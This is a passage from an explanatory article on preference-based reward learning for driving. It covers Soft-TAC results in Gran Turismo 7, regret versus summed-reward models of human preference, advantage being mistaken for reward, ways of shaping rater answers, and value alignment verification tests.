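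On the landing task, agents succeeded in 70% of runs with Soft-TAC and 50% with the usual loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two simulated robot tasks also showed no clear advantage for Soft-TAC. The strongest results come from Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game.

### What a racing game can show

The researchers taught three driving styles. For fast driving, they sampled 1,429 pairs from 56 laps by the game's built-in drivers and marked the faster lap in each pair as preferred. For aggressive and timid driving, they made 118 pairs from 79 races and ranked each pair by measures such as collisions, overtaking attempts and leaving the track. No independent raters judged any of these pairs.

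The reward for fast driving had only one learned weight, for progress along the track. Soft-TAC set this weight to 7.0, and the resulting agent's lap times averaged 270.7 seconds. The average was 277.7 seconds with the weight of 0.5 learned using the usual loss, and 276.0 seconds with the game agent's default of 1.0. An engineer could also have tried raising the weight by hand to get faster laps.

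The aggressive reward is more worrying because, with either loss, the learned penalty for collisions fell almost to zero. Soft-TAC's agents hit other cars and left the track more often than agents with the default reward, but they didn't attempt significantly more overtakes or finish in better positions. The timid reward raised the collision penalty from the default 0.5 to 2.4, and its agents had fewer collisions and finished further back.

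These results show that a learned reward can capture a driving style from a modest number of pairs. The reward also generalised to some extent, since the pairs came from 19 cars and the learned weights still produced the intended styles across all 552 cars in the game. But all the driving took place on one circuit, and the game has no pedestrians, junctions or injuries, so the results provide no evidence about how much risk people would accept on a road.

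Developers of road cars should note that if the preferred examples contain more collisions, the learned reward can give collisions no weight. The aggressive reward would very probably fail the parked-car check, which would be reason enough to keep the collision penalty out of the learned part of a road car's reward.

### Judging decisions by regret

All these methods add up the reward along a trajectory and assume that people prefer the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond more to regret, which is how far a trajectory falls short of the best one available. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a short clip is

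$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward during the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the highest total reward that the car could still collect from that point.

Their example has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a crash is likely at the start but the car escapes with a scrape. With made-up values, the calculation looks like this:

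| Clip | $V^*$ at the start | Reward during the clip | $V^*$ at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 10 | 0 | −50 | 60 |
| Escapes with a scrape | 5 | −5 | 10 | 0 |

The first clip has the higher summed reward, because nothing bad has happened yet. The usual model would predict that 99% of people prefer it. The regret model predicts that nearly everyone prefers the escape, which is surely right. The HALO team's roughly 100 clips that stop just before a collision are like the first clip.

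Regret also separates good decisions from good luck. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody loses no summed reward, even though the decision was bad. Waymo's raters know how each scene turned out, so they may judge a risky decision that ended well less harshly than a passenger would.

In the researchers' human study, which used a simple grid world, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to behaviour that better matched people's preferences. The researchers prove that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one, and that summed reward lacks this guarantee in several settings. The regret model relies on people being able to recognise the best available action, which is easier in a grid world than in a skidding car.

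### What the usual model learns instead

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if people judge by regret but developers fit the summed-reward model, training recovers the optimal advantage rather than a reward. The optimal advantage measures how much worse each action is than the best one in the same situation, so the best action always gets 0, even if that action is to scrape a wall.

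A car that always picks the action with the highest advantage still drives well, which helps explain why the usual model often works even though it describes people poorly. If actions have predictable results, the ranking of whole drives from the same starting point also stays correct, so the parked-car check is still useful.

Treating an advantage as a reward can cause problems when conditions change. A true reward might include a 50-point penalty for a collision, which applies on both dry tarmac and ice. The advantage might encode that no action is better than braking 30 m before an obstacle, which is true only on dry tarmac. A developer who reuses the advantage as a reward on ice could get a car that brakes too late. For off-road vehicles, where the ground changes constantly, this risk may matter more than the choice between two training losses.

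### Changing the question instead of the model

Researchers can also try to bring people's answers closer to the preference model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (last updated in 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three methods meant to change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. All the experiments used grid worlds whose scoring rules the participants had learned.

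In an experiment with about 40 people in each group, showing people each path's summed reward or regret clearly moved their answers towards whichever quantity they saw. This method isn't practical for real driving because developers would need the reward they are trying to learn to calculate those numbers.

Training people to use one of the two models also worked, with ten people per group. However, the rewards learned from people trained to use summed reward were worse than those learned from untrained people, even though the trained people's answers fitted the model better. When participants trained in one grid world and answered questions in another, training towards summed reward still had an effect, but training towards regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue was the reason. Regret training also had less room to improve answers, because untrained people's answers in that experiment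 already fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted summed reward.

Rewording the question is the easiest option and had the weakest effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already judging decisions. With only nine people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

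For driving, fitting a regret model seems wiser than training raters to judge clips by summed reward. A rater who strictly followed that training would have to approve of a car heading for a wall if the clip ended before the crash.

### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) asked in *Value Alignment Verification* whether a short test could certify that a robot's values match a person's. They count a robot as aligned if, from every situation, its behaviour scores as high under the person's reward function as the best possible behaviour, or falls short by no more than an agreed margin.

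Suppose a car's reward depends only on metres of progress and seconds spent very close to other road users. The tester asks the car to choose between two pairs of trajectories:

- 5 m of progress with no close driving, or 20 m with one second of it. The tester prefers the 5 m.
- 5 m of progress with no close driving, or 40 m with one second of it. The tester prefers the 40 m.

A car gives both answers only if its reward increases with progress and penalises a second of close driving as much as losing between 15 and 35 m of progress. The two questions are enough if every value in that range leads to driving that the tester considers best. Otherwise, the tester needs to ask more questions to narrow the range.

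The method works the same way with more features. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the test is complete when all remaining combinations lead to aligned behaviour. Brown and colleagues prove that such a test can certify exact alignment, assuming mainly that the robot always acts optimally for its own reward and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the robot and the person share.

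In a driving simulation, a program with a known reward stood in for the human and answered 100 preference questions. From those answers, the researchers built a six-question test that correctly classified every reward in their test set as aligned or misaligned. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate. The gap suggests that inconsistent answers or missing features reduce accuracy a lot, though a pilot can't show which.

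They also prove that two queries can certify approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments. But the tester must be able to build any test environment, and each query must reveal everything the robot would do in it, conditions that no road test comes close to meeting.

The assumption that a car acts on its learned reward is doubtful for current cars, since the model in *DriveDPO* still caused collisions after training on a score that vetoes them. A car could therefore answer every question correctly and still drive badly. It is also hard to guarantee that the tester and the car use the same features. If the tester worries about a lorry door opening and the car's features don't include doors, no question about progress and distance will reveal that omission.

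Rejecting a reward because it gives a wrong answer depends much less on these assumptions. If a car's reward scores hitting the lorry higher than waiting behind it, developers have good reason to reject that reward, whatever features it uses and however well the car acts on it.
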